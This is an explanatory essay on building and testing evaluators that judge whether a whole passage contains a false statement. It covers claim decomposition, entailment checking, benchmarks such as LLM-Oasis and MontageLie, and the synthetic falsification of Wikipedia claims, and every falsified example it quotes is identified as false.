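# Building whole-passage factuality evaluators from synthetically falsified claims and human-checked test sets

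## What it means to judge the factuality of a whole passage

A factuality evaluator is a program that takes a text, usually one that a language model wrote, and reports whether it contains a false statement. Some evaluators check a single isolated sentence. A whole-passage evaluator takes several sentences of raw text together and returns one verdict on all of them. It might receive something like this:

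> Albert Einstein was a German-born theoretical physicist who formulated the theory of quantum mechanics, one of the pillars of modern physics. His work also influenced the philosophy of science. People know him best for the formula E = mc², which many call the most famous equation in the world.

The correct verdict is False. Einstein developed the theory of relativity; quantum mechanics came from Heisenberg, Schrödinger and others. The mistake is easy to miss because Einstein did contribute to early quantum theory, quantum mechanics is a pillar of modern physics, and the rest of the passage is true. The example is adapted from *Truth or Mirage?* (Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator receives the text with no suspicious phrase marked and no reference document, so it must find its own evidence or rely on what it retained from training.

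People want a program that judges factuality because false statements keep reaching readers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims then circulating online, even after it had published articles on them. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) covers a report published by the consulting firm that turned out to contain hallucinations, meaning generated content that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Human checkers can catch such errors, but they are expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check short model-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They estimated that checking 6,500 more would cost $26,000. An automatic evaluator could screen every answer before release, or supply the reward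 signal when developers train a model to be more accurate.

### Claims, evidence and entailment

Evaluators usually check a passage claim by claim. A claim, also called an atomic fact, is a short, self-contained statement of one fact. The Einstein passage contains about six claims, including that Einstein was a German-born physicist and that his work influenced the philosophy of science. Sentences are too coarse a unit. Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in the biographies ChatGPT wrote at the time, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

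Some sentences contain no claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a model's answer that compared the pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. No source could confirm or refute the comparison, so the method skips it, along with advice, opinion and fiction.

Evidence is whatever text the evaluator checks a claim against, such as an encyclopedia page or a set of search results. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of tests for hallucination detectors, distinguishes three possibilities: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. Deciding between them is a standard problem called natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For fact-checking, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. In examples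 from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the premise that two women are hugging entails that they are showing affection, while the premise that musicians are performing for us is neutral towards the hypothesis that they are famous.

An evaluator can label a false claim neutral even when the evidence is accurate and about the right person. For example, an encyclopedia sentence stating that Einstein developed relativity does not strictly contradict the claim that he formulated quantum mechanics, since one person could have done both. The evaluator's designer therefore has to decide how to treat neutral claims.

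Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) faced this difficulty when they built *FEVER*, an early large dataset for checking single claims. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Under the cautious labelling guidelines, evidence that Shakira is a Colombian singer was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

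FEVER also differs from plain NLI in that the system isn't given the premise and has to find it in Wikipedia. In 2018 that was the hardest part. The best baseline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence. FEVER's claims average 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) and have no surrounding passage, so a system never has to work out which part of a longer text might be false.

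### Factuality and faithfulness

The definition of hallucination above joins two standards with "or": factuality and faithfulness. Factuality is a text's agreement with facts about the world, while faithfulness is its agreement with a given source document, whether or not the source is right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies hallucinations by which of the two they violate.

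*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which factuality and faithfulness to a source conflict. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they were held according to the document. The answer "Paris" is factual but unfaithful to the document, while "Mars" is faithful but false.

Summaries can also include true information that is missing from their source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model's summary of a news article about the London mayoral race. The model added the year, 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article. It also invented a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin. True additions were rare, as over 90% of the material that the summarisers brought in from outside the document was wrong.

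Researchers disagree about whether one word should cover both failures. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to its current use for almost any fluent falsehood. In their example, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone working on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues would keep the single word but require every test to specify what counts as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

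Bang and colleagues instead reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treat factuality as a separate problem. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, they consider the answer outdated rather than hallucinated. The distinction is practical because the two problems have different remedies. For example, declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but doesn't add to its knowledge.

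But their distinction is hard to use in a whole-passage evaluator. The evaluator has access to the text but not to the training data of the model that wrote it, so it can only check the Tokyo answer against the facts and judge it false. The verdict therefore depends on the date of the check. Scirè and colleagues acknowledge that some of their true passages may become outdated as Wikipedia changes.

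### The formal task

Scirè and colleagues define the task in one line. The input is a passage t and the output is a label y, either True or False. If C(t) stands for the set of claims in t, the rule is:

**y = True if every claim in C(t) is true; otherwise y = False.**

A single inaccuracy makes a passage False, however minor the error or long the passage. The False label is narrower than "hallucination", because a true statement that the available evidence doesn't support should not make a passage False.

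The usual method, decompose-then-verify, splits the text into claims, checks each one against evidence, and combines the results. FActScore applied this method to biographies in 2023. Human annotators revised a language model's draft list of the atomic facts in each biography, and others marked whether Wikipedia supported each fact. The score is the fraction of facts that are supported. An automated version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a language model for the judgments, reproduced the human scores with an error rate below 2%. "Supported" means backed by a source that readers have chosen to trust, and every fact counts equally. With one false claim in six, the Einstein passage would score 83%.

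Min and colleagues chose a percentage score because they thought a yes-or-no verdict was inadequate for long texts. They compare two biographies that score 66.7% and 10.0%, which would both get zero under an all-or-nothing rule. The objection is strong for the models of that time. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each and averaged 58%, so nearly all of them would have been labeled False and the label would not have been very informative.

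The binary verdict is useful when errors are scarce and somebody has to decide whether a particular text can be released unchanged. Even then, as Belikova and Rykov point out, it does not show where an error is or how much of the text it affects. A pipeline that labels individual claims can produce either a score, by averaging the labels, or a binary verdict, by returning False as soon as one claim fails.

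### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Papers often call this task "end-to-end factuality evaluation", but "end-to-end" is ambiguous. It can describe the task, meaning that the evaluator takes raw text and returns a verdict without anyone supplying claims or evidence. It can also describe the system, meaning that a single trained model performs every step from text to verdict.

Scirè and colleagues' evaluator is end-to-end only in the task it performs. One small model extracts claims, another retrieves evidence, a third performs NLI, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use "end-to-end" to describe the system. They train a single model to group related claims, decide whether a group needs a web search, condense the search results into notes and label every claim, all within one continuous transcript. The search engine remains an outside tool. EAVer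 returns a list of labelled claims, so anyone who wants one verdict on the passage still has to apply the rule that a single false claim makes the passage False.

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) takes an intermediate approach. Its model extracts and labels all the claims in a single pass, but a separate step runs the searches beforehand. The researchers wanted a faster replacement for the VeriScore pipeline, which needs roughly 60 model and search calls and takes about 100 seconds for a typical response.

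### LLM-Oasis and balanced accuracy

Scirè and colleagues built the LLM-Oasis dataset from Wikipedia to train and test whole-passage evaluators, and they believe it is the largest of its kind. It contains 681,201 claims and 81,275 pairs of passages. Each pair has a factual passage and a falsified one, meant to differ only where a language model altered one claim. Human checking then produced a test set of about 2,000 examples.

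That last group is a gold set, meaning test examples whose labels people have checked. The rest is silver data, which a program generated and labelled and nobody has checked item by item. The authors recommend the silver data for developing systems and the gold set for measuring them. The altered statement in each pair is a falsified claim, and the deliberate mistake it brings into the passage is an injected error. A natural error is one that a language model makes without being asked to. The False passages in LLM-Oasis get their label from injected errors, so a score on the gold set is direct evidence only about those.

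The score in question is balanced accuracy. The software library scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* defines it as the average of the recall on each class, where recall is the share of a class that the system labels correctly. Here that means averaging the accuracy on factual texts and the accuracy on falsified ones. Take an invented test of 100 passages, 80 of them factual and 20 falsified:

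| | Evaluator returns True | Evaluator returns False | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 factual passages | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| 20 falsified passages | 12 | 8 | 40% |

Plain accuracy is (76 + 8) / 100, or 84%, which looks respectable for a program that let 12 of 20 falsified passages through. Balanced accuracy is (95% + 40%) / 2, or 67.5%. The gap arises because the evaluator leans towards True and most of the passages happen to be true. MathWorks' *Computing the posterior balanced accuracy* describes the same effect: plain accuracy gives too optimistic an estimate when a biased classifier meets an unbalanced test set. (A related measure, the false support rate, counts the unsupported claims that an evaluator wrongly accepts.)

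About half the passages in the LLM-Oasis gold set contain an injected error, so plain and balanced accuracy are nearly equal there. But on the invented test, a program that returned True for every passage would score 80% on plain accuracy and 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

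## What is lost when claims are checked one at a time

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the verdict on a passage depends on what goes into C(t), its set of claims. The builder must therefore first choose the unit of judgment, which can be the atomic claim, the sentence, a group of related claims or the whole passage. Atomic claims, the usual choice, are easy to search for and compare with evidence. But a list of them may leave out the conditions, causes, order of events and identity of the person that the passage conveys.

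### Context lost in splitting

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SAFE, a pipeline that splits answers into claims with a language model and checks each claim through Google. A model's answer said the gold price could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE reduced this to "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more". Without the condition, the checker looks for evidence about a different forecast. In the same study, four annotators read 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers and judged 12.68% incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% had lost one side of a comparison.

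Removing a claim's context can change its verdict. On a second set of answers, chosen because incomplete facts were common in them, annotators rewrote each incomplete fact so that it could stand alone. The researchers ran the same checker on both versions, and 24.9% of the rewritten facts received a different label. The checker labeled far fewer of the rewritten facts as supported and more as contradicted, so a pipeline that checks incomplete facts as they are tends to overrate the text.

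Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, inspected cases that a checker judged correctly before the text was split but incorrectly afterwards. They found four kinds of fault: missing context, ambiguous wording, too many fragments and altered meaning. The usual fault depends on the splitter's design. In one of their examples, a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter ends by saying that the aircraft's success will depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore's splitter, which is designed to produce the smallest possible facts, returned "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't mention the aircraft or its success. VeriScore's splitter, which keeps only verifiable claims, dropped the sentence.

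### Assertions that resist splitting or span sentences

Some assertions cannot be split into atomic claims without changing their meaning. The gold forecast is a conditional, so splitting it into "jewellery demand will disappear" and "the price will drop" would produce two predictions that the answer never made.

Causal statements pose a similar difficulty. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but the second does not explain the first. An extractor can keep the whole sentence as one claim so that the checker can assess the causal connection, but that claim is no longer a single fact, and the evidence has to address the connection between the two halves.

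When a cause and its effect are in separate sentences, the extractor may not produce a claim that links them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 1.24 missing relations per answer, counting only relations of time, cause and condition, compared with 24.5 facts that SAFE extracted. That share is small, but a single false link can change whether the passage is judged factual.

### True claims about the wrong person

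Chiang and Lee asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model described a man born in 1936 who died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on a swimmer called Dick Hanley, born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name, who died in 1970. Every claim in the biography is supported by one page or the other, so its FActScore is 100%, even though it combines two men into one who never existed.

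To see how often this happens, they collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 people per name on average. They gave each model five retrieved passages and asked for a biography. Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then links each group to the best-matching Wikipedia page and checks the group against that page only. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

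| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reverses the order of the last two models. Llama copied the retrieved sentences more closely, which helped it produce supported claims, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name. The models made these errors on their own, but the test deliberately uses shared names to elicit them, so the gap doesn't show how often models merge people in ordinary biographies. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but was more lenient, giving Llama 86.4%.

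### MontageLie: true events in a false order

The order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a retelling puts her going out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts to Amy even though each event is still true.

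Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains texts of this kind. They began with published summaries of novels and television episodes, which they treated as correct. gpt-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new text from the shuffled list, receiving one event at a time with the instruction that it happened after everything so far. They had first tried giving the model the whole list at once, but it often did not keep to the shuffled order.

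The researchers control the difficulty with a quantity called the shuffle degree. For n events, it is the number of pairs that appear in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs there are:

**Shuffle degree = pairs out of order / (n(n − 1) / 2)**

Five events make ten pairs. The orders below are invented to show one case at each of the benchmark's four levels:

| Order of events | Pairs out of order | Shuffle degree | Level (range) |
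|---|---|---|---|
| 5 3 4 1 2 | 8 | 0.8 | Easy (0.80–0.90) |
| 4 3 1 5 2 | 6 | 0.6 | Medium (0.55–0.65) |
| 3 1 2 5 4 | 3 | 0.3 | Hard (0.30–0.40) |
| 1 2 4 3 5 | 1 | 0.1 | Extremely hard (0.05–0.15) |

A lower degree makes the lie harder to detect, because the text stays closer to the truth. The benchmark has 1,303 instances. Each contains a source document averaging about 4,200 words, the correct summary and four lies, one for each degree. It also contains a paraphrase of the summary and of each lie, using a different narrative technique such as a flashback. The paraphrases are needed because an honest writer may also mention events out of order, and an evaluator shouldn't penalise that.

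Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 lies and 200 paraphrases. At every level, they found that at least 96% of the lies differed in meaning from the correct summary, at least 98% kept its events intact, and at least 94% read smoothly. The check is fairly light, since the annotators had only five instances in common. They also looked for a change in meaning, which is a looser condition than implying a false cause. At the hardest level, where a text may differ from the truth by a single swap of neighbouring events, some lies may not mislead readers about anything important.

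The researchers scored evaluators by AUC-ROC, the chance that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen correct text a higher score than a randomly chosen lie. FActScore, running on gpt-4o-mini, averaged 50.5%, while guessing gives 50%. The test's construction nearly guarantees this result, since FActScore checks only whether each fact is true and nearly all of them are. AlignScore and the better version of SummaC, which check sentence by sentence, did slightly better, at 56.6% and 55.9%.

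The same gpt-4o-mini averaged 64.2% when it was given the source and the whole text and asked for one consistency score. Its average fell from 68.8% on the easy falsehoods to 58.6% on the hardest. Checking the whole text gave the model access to the error, but the model still often missed it. Qwen3-32B reached 63.5%, Llama 3.3-70B reached only 58.7%, and the smallest models were near chance.

None of these was a leading model even in 2025, and much stronger ones are available now, so 64% is not necessarily a ceiling on whole-text judging. The 50.5% is less likely to change, because a better model inside FActScore would only confirm more reliably that each event occurred. MontageLie also supplies the source document, so it tests faithfulness. An evaluator that had to find its own evidence about the order of events would have a harder task.

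### DoveScore and its gain

Zheng, Lapata and Pan then built an evaluator, DoveScore, that keeps the splitting and adds a check on order. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", whose position in a text doesn't matter. A checker verifies both kinds against the source. A sorter then lists the verified events twice, in the order the source gives and in the order the text gives, and computes the shuffle degree between the two lists. The final score is:

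**DoveScore = α × (share of events verified) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts verified)**

Here α is the proportion of facts that are events. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, with a shuffle degree of 0.3. FActScore would give it 100%. DoveScore would give it 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 76%.

DoveScore, also using gpt-4o-mini, averaged 65.3% on MontageLie, 14.8 points above FActScore and more than 8 points above any other method that checks sentences or facts. It was only 1 point above the same model reading the whole text at once. On the hardest lies it scored 57.9%, below both gpt-4o-mini (58.6%) and Qwen3-32B (59.2%).

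The formula may explain the weak result on subtle lies. With a shuffle degree of 0.1, the text in the example above would score 92%. An accurate version would score 90% if the checker wrongly rejected one of its eight events, so an ordinary checking mistake lowers the score more than a small reordering does. DoveScore's main advantage over a single whole-text prompt is therefore that it reports which part of the score was low. It also handles only one kind of relation, the order of events. The Mount Fuji sentence contains no events to sort, so its false "because" would pass.

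### Omissions

A passage can mislead by leaving something out, which gives a claim-by-claim checker nothing to check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a user asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1-70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, which was true until an executive order of March 2025, but did not explain why. The response scored 100% on precision, the share of its claims that are correct, but 33.72% on recall, the share of relevant facts that it covers.

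Measuring recall requires a list of what a good answer would contain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built such lists for 1,096 questions in the FactRBench benchmark. For 447 questions from Reddit, they extracted facts from highly rated human answers. For the other 649, they pooled facts their checker confirmed in answers from four language models. GPT-4o had a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 52.4%. Its recall was 77.1% on the questions with model-written references, which drew partly on its own answers, and 16.5% on the Reddit questions. Recall thus depends heavily on the source of the reference facts, and it can be low because the human answers varied, even if the model left out nothing essential.

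Work on news has looked more closely at deceptive omissions. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort the omissions its detector had found in 1,000 English and Chinese articles. The model arrived at eight types, including missing background, missing comparisons, missing consequences and silence about who was responsible. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studied the headlines and images that preview news stories. Misleading headlines usually kept the article's topic but changed what it implied, and correcting them often meant restoring the missing context rather than rewriting them.

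These omissions are hard to find from the text alone. *RCMN* (2026) found that models given only a claim and its context could often infer how readers would interpret the claim and what its writer intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the claim misled, particularly when that depended on missing information. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) therefore has a model write out the missing fact, so that later steps can use the fact itself, not just a signal that something is missing.

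It is reasonable for a True-or-False evaluator to leave omissions out of the label, because the rule concerns claims that the passage makes, and an answer can be uninformative without being false. Merged people and reordered events should count, because they can lead readers to believe something false. For example, a reader of the Hanley biography would believe that one man was born in 1936 and died in 1970. That belief belongs in C(t) even though no single sentence may state it.

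### Attempts to repair decomposition

VeriFact, a method by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, repairs SAFE's list of claims before anyone checks it. Three language models look for incomplete facts and missing relations. If any of them flags a problem, a language model restores the missing context or writes a new claim for the missing relation. Individually, the three models agreed rather poorly with human annotators, but together they caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing relations. False alarms do little harm because rewriting a complete fact usually leaves it correct.

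On the set chosen for its difficult cases, 22.5% of VeriFact's facts were incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE and 41.7% for the best rival. GPT-4o counted the incomplete facts and was also one of the three models that flagged the problems, which could favour VeriFact. However, the figure was still only 26.3% for a version without GPT-4o, so this overlap probably explains little of the gain. VeriFact needs several extra model calls for each answer.

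*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole sentences and splits only the complicated ones. For each sentence with something checkable, a model lists the pairs of entities that the sentence explicitly connects, and a program treats each pair as a link in a graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. Links that remain undecided go back into a rewritten claim, which is used for a new search.

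They tested this on sentences from model-written answers, using GPT-4o-mini. On the 2,468 sentences that all three systems covered, the results were:

| System | Balanced accuracy, two labels | Balanced accuracy, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FastFact | 65.1% | 48.0% |

With two labels, supported or not, ElementCheck and VeriScore perform equally well. ElementCheck is better at separating contradicted sentences from undecided ones, and it checks 17.5 units per answer, compared with 33.6 for VeriScore. The graph itself contributes little. When the researchers chose the same share of sentences to split by length, by number of entities or at random, balanced accuracy was 65.1–65.7%, compared with 66.1% with the graph. Splitting less often seems to matter more than the exact rule for when to split. Wang and colleagues acknowledge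 that judging sentences only partly deals with causes and evidence that run across paragraphs.

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claims as they are but changes how evidence is used to judge them. It builds a network of probabilities in which each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true and each retrieved passage with about a 99% chance. A language model estimates whether each passage entails or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages entail or contradict one another. Suppose one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The weight for the claim being true is roughly 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and for its being false 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which gives about a 31% chance that it is true. Allowing for the small chance that a passage is itself wrong brings this to 32%. If a third passage contradicts the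 second, the probability rises to 59%.

On 157 biographies with human labels, FactReasoner had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's method on the same Llama model. F1 balances missed facts against wrongly accepted ones. Nearly all the gain came from letting each claim use the passages retrieved for other claims. Adding relations between passages made no difference, because most of them were agreement. On datasets without human labels, FactReasoner's scores were similar to its rivals'. The number of comparisons grows quickly: 31 claims with three passages each could require nearly 2,900 claim-and-passage comparisons, while FActScore's method needs 31 prompts. The network also has no links between claims, so it cannot directly detect when two well-supported claims describe different men.

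Other methods train the splitting step. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that the claim size that works best varies by checker, and trained a small program to decide how far to split for a given checker. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained the splitter and then examined the remaining errors. In one recurring error, the opposite of the gold-price fault, the splitter left a statement with several parts whole, and the checker accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts.

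### The case for splitting

That last error is the main argument for small units. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes a summary sentence saying that airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control but that experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. The sentence breaks into four facts, one of them unsupported, and a checker that evaluates the whole sentence at once may accept it because the other three are supported.

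Even so, splitting statements into separate facts did not reliably improve accuracy in the researchers' tests. They used ten datasets of human-labelled statements. In nine, they split each statement into its facts, usually two to four; the statements in the tenth were already single facts. A statement passed only if every fact did. GPT-4's average balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, one version of SummaC lost 3.3, and the researchers' own best model fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, and they advise against it until it brings a clear benefit. They add that splitting may still be needed to find evidence, even if it isn't needed to judge a statement against that evidence.

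Their test compared sentences with atomic facts, so it doesn't show that a whole passage is a good unit to check. Hu and colleagues varied the length of the text by joining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers, then had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 was highest with no splitting (0.94) and fell to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it was 0.62 with no splitting, 0.73 with six claims and 0.62 again with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no greater than the number of sentences.

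They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, where k_o is the complexity of the original text and k_d that of a typical claim split from it. Let e be the chance that a single search brings back misleading evidence, and E the combined chance of error from splitting and from many searches. Then:

**Gain from splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)**

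With invented values of e = 0.1 and E = 0.2, splitting raises a weak checker that is right on 60% of whole texts and 85% of claims from 54% to 68%. It lowers a strong checker that is right on 90% of whole texts and 94% of claims from 81% to about 75%. The researchers didn't measure the noise terms separately, so the formula explains their results but can't predict the outcome for a new system. It fits their results on single Wikipedia sentences, where FActScore's splitter raised the weak AlignScore from 54.8% to 56.9% and cut the stronger MiniCheck from 80.0% to 71.1%. If the formula holds generally, better checkers should need less splitting.

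Whether splitting claims helps depends on evidence as well as length. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each small claim came with evidence matched to it. Attaching the same evidence to every claim brought no improvement on two of the datasets and could make results worse.

Splitting a passage into claims has one advantage that accuracy figures don't capture. An editor can see which claim to correct, and can open the evidence and disagree with the verdict. A single False on a 300-word passage doesn't show where the error is or which evidence to check. The *Alignment Bottleneck* study leaves to future work whether lists of small verdicts help fact-checkers or just give them more to read. A builder can also get most of the benefit of splitting with little extra work by judging larger units first and splitting only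 the ones that fail.

### Choosing a unit for the text

For short answers and single sentences, the sentence is the better unit to check, particularly with a strong checker. Splitting them adds work and noise, though it may still be useful for searching.

Checking atomic claims works best on biographies and encyclopedia entries, which consist largely of facts that don't depend on one another. Even there, the builder has to group the claims by person or thing and check that all the claims in a group are true of the same one. An evaluator that checks claims one at a time can do well on LLM-Oasis, where the injected error is a single altered claim, but a good score there isn't evidence that it would notice a biography that merges two people or a story that tells events in the wrong order.

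In narratives, incident reports and case histories, much of the meaning depends on the order of events, so checking them requires either a judge that reads the whole passage or an order check in addition to the claim checks. In the MontageLie results, neither is dependable with small models. Explanations, forecasts and advice depend on conditions and causes, so each unit should be at least a full sentence, with any condition from a neighbouring sentence written into it and a separate claim for each causal link. Long answers that cover several topics are best divided into a few groups of related sentences, since an intermediate number of pieces worked better in the nine-sentence test than either the whole text or the full list of atomic facts. Where leaving something out could do harm, as in a summary of a drug's side effects, the evaluator also needs a list of what the text ought to contain,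 whatever unit it uses.

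## Turning source claims into a matched pair of factual and falsified passages

To build LLM-Oasis, Scirè and colleagues falsified individual atomic claims for evaluators that judge whole passages. They gave GPT-4 short Wikipedia passages. For each passage, GPT-4 listed the claims, made one of them false, rewrote the passage truthfully, and then wrote a near-copy of the rewrite containing the false claim. The rewrite and the near-copy form a matched pair.

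### From a Wikipedia page to a list of claims

The method needs source text reliable enough that a program can label its contents True without checking them. Scirè and colleagues chose Wikipedia because it covers many topics and its editors revise it often. They kept only the most visited English pages of 2023, reasoning that popular pages contain well-established information. Their paper gives the cut-off as the top 80,000 pages in one place and 100,000 in another.

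A program divided each page into overlapping five-sentence windows, each starting one sentence after the previous one, and picked one window per page at random. A window usually contains several claims, which makes the task harder than checking FEVER's isolated claims.

The paper's main example is a passage about the Amazon rainforest, shorter than the usual five sentences. GPT-4 turned it into five claims, shortened and partly reworded here:

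1. Amazonia is another name for the Amazon rainforest.
2. It is a moist broadleaf forest.
3. It covers most of the Amazon basin.
4. The region includes parts of nine nations.
5. Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest.

The researchers told GPT-4 to write claims of at most 15 words that made sense without the rest of the passage, each with a noun rather than a pronoun as its subject. The word limit encourages the model to put one fact in each claim, and a self-contained claim can later be used as a search query. The researchers also told GPT-4 to include every claim in its original order, so that the list could serve as an outline for the new passages.

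GPT-4 did not always follow the instructions. The second claim above also begins with "It" in the paper, and the fourth mentions "the region" without identifying it.

### Falsifying one claim

GPT-4 then subtly altered one claim to make it seriously wrong. In the Amazon example, it replaced the fifth claim with "The majority of the forest is contained within Peru", which is plausible because Peru does contain part of the forest.

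The model was told to choose the claim most relevant to the passage, which discourages errors in trivial details. It was not allowed to change dates, numbers or the names of people, places or organisations. Plain negations, such as changing "was" to "was not", were also ruled out because earlier work on hand-written NLI datasets had shown the drawbacks of such easy contradictions.

Scirè and colleagues falsified only one claim per passage to make the task harder. An evaluator with a 40% chance of noticing any given false claim would reject 40% of passages with one false claim, but 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of passages with three, assuming it notices each independently. A passage in LLM-Oasis yields 8.4 claims on average, so about 88% of the claims in a falsified passage are still true.

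### Writing the two passages

For the factual passage, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase the Wikipedia text, keeping its meaning but sharing as few words as possible with the original. They didn't use the original text because language models have probably read it in training, and because an evaluator that searches for evidence might retrieve the passage it was checking. In the example, "moist" became "damp", and the passage ends "with Brazil housing 60% of the rainforest".

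Paraphrasing loses some detail. The factual passages average 82.9 tokens, 17% fewer than the originals. The Amazon paraphrase changes the share of the basin covered by forest from most of it to "a significant portion". The weaker statement is still true, so the label remains correct.

GPT-4 had to keep the falsified passage as close as possible to the paraphrase, except for the false part. The falsified Amazon passage matches the paraphrase up to the last clause, which becomes "and the majority of the forest is contained within Peru". If GPT-4 had written the passage from scratch, it might have introduced other errors or a different style, and nobody could tell which difference an evaluator had responded to.

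The paper summarises the two writing steps in formulas. Let M be GPT-4, C the list of extracted claims, and C′ the same list with one claim replaced by its falsified version. The factual passage F and the falsified passage U are then:

**F = M(C)**

**U = M(C′, F)**

### Size, cost and the single prompt

| | Number | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | 81,275 | 99.7 |
| Extracted claims | 681,201 | 8.6 |
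| Falsified claims | 81,275 | 9.0 |
| Factual passages | 81,275 | 82.9 |
| Falsified passages | 81,275 | 86.5 |

The researchers put all the steps into one prompt, though the formulas could be read as separate model calls, and GPT-4 returned all the outputs in one structured reply. Generating the dataset cost about $2,000, or roughly 2.5 cents per pair. They estimate that separate prompts would have cost about four times as much, because each would have had to repeat the Wikipedia passage.

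They tried both approaches during development and saw no substantial improvement from separate prompts. They compared the two by reading outputs and report no figures, so they could have missed a modest difference. In a sample of the final data, human checkers accepted 98.55% of the falsified claims and about 90% of the generated passages.

The cost comparison omits two drawbacks of the single prompt. First, GPT-4 has the original passage and the true claim in its context when it writes the falsified passage, although the formula for U includes neither. Second, a program cannot check one step before the next begins, so a badly extracted claim affects both passages. The whole job cost $2,000 at GPT-4's prices, so a builder with a cheaper model could probably afford separate calls with a check after each.

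### Where the procedure slips

The Amazon example breaks the researchers' rules because replacing Brazil with Peru changes a place name. Their guidelines for human checkers include two more examples that break the rules. GPT-4 turned "was" into "was not" in a claim about a music remix, and in the other example it replaced Billy Bob Thornton with Brad Pitt.

Scirè and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The rate matters because they present their falsifications as subtler than FEVER's, which they describe as ranging from simple negations to swaps of related entities. Swapping Brazil and Peru would be a change of the second kind. A program could catch most violations by comparing the names, numbers and negations in each pair of claims.

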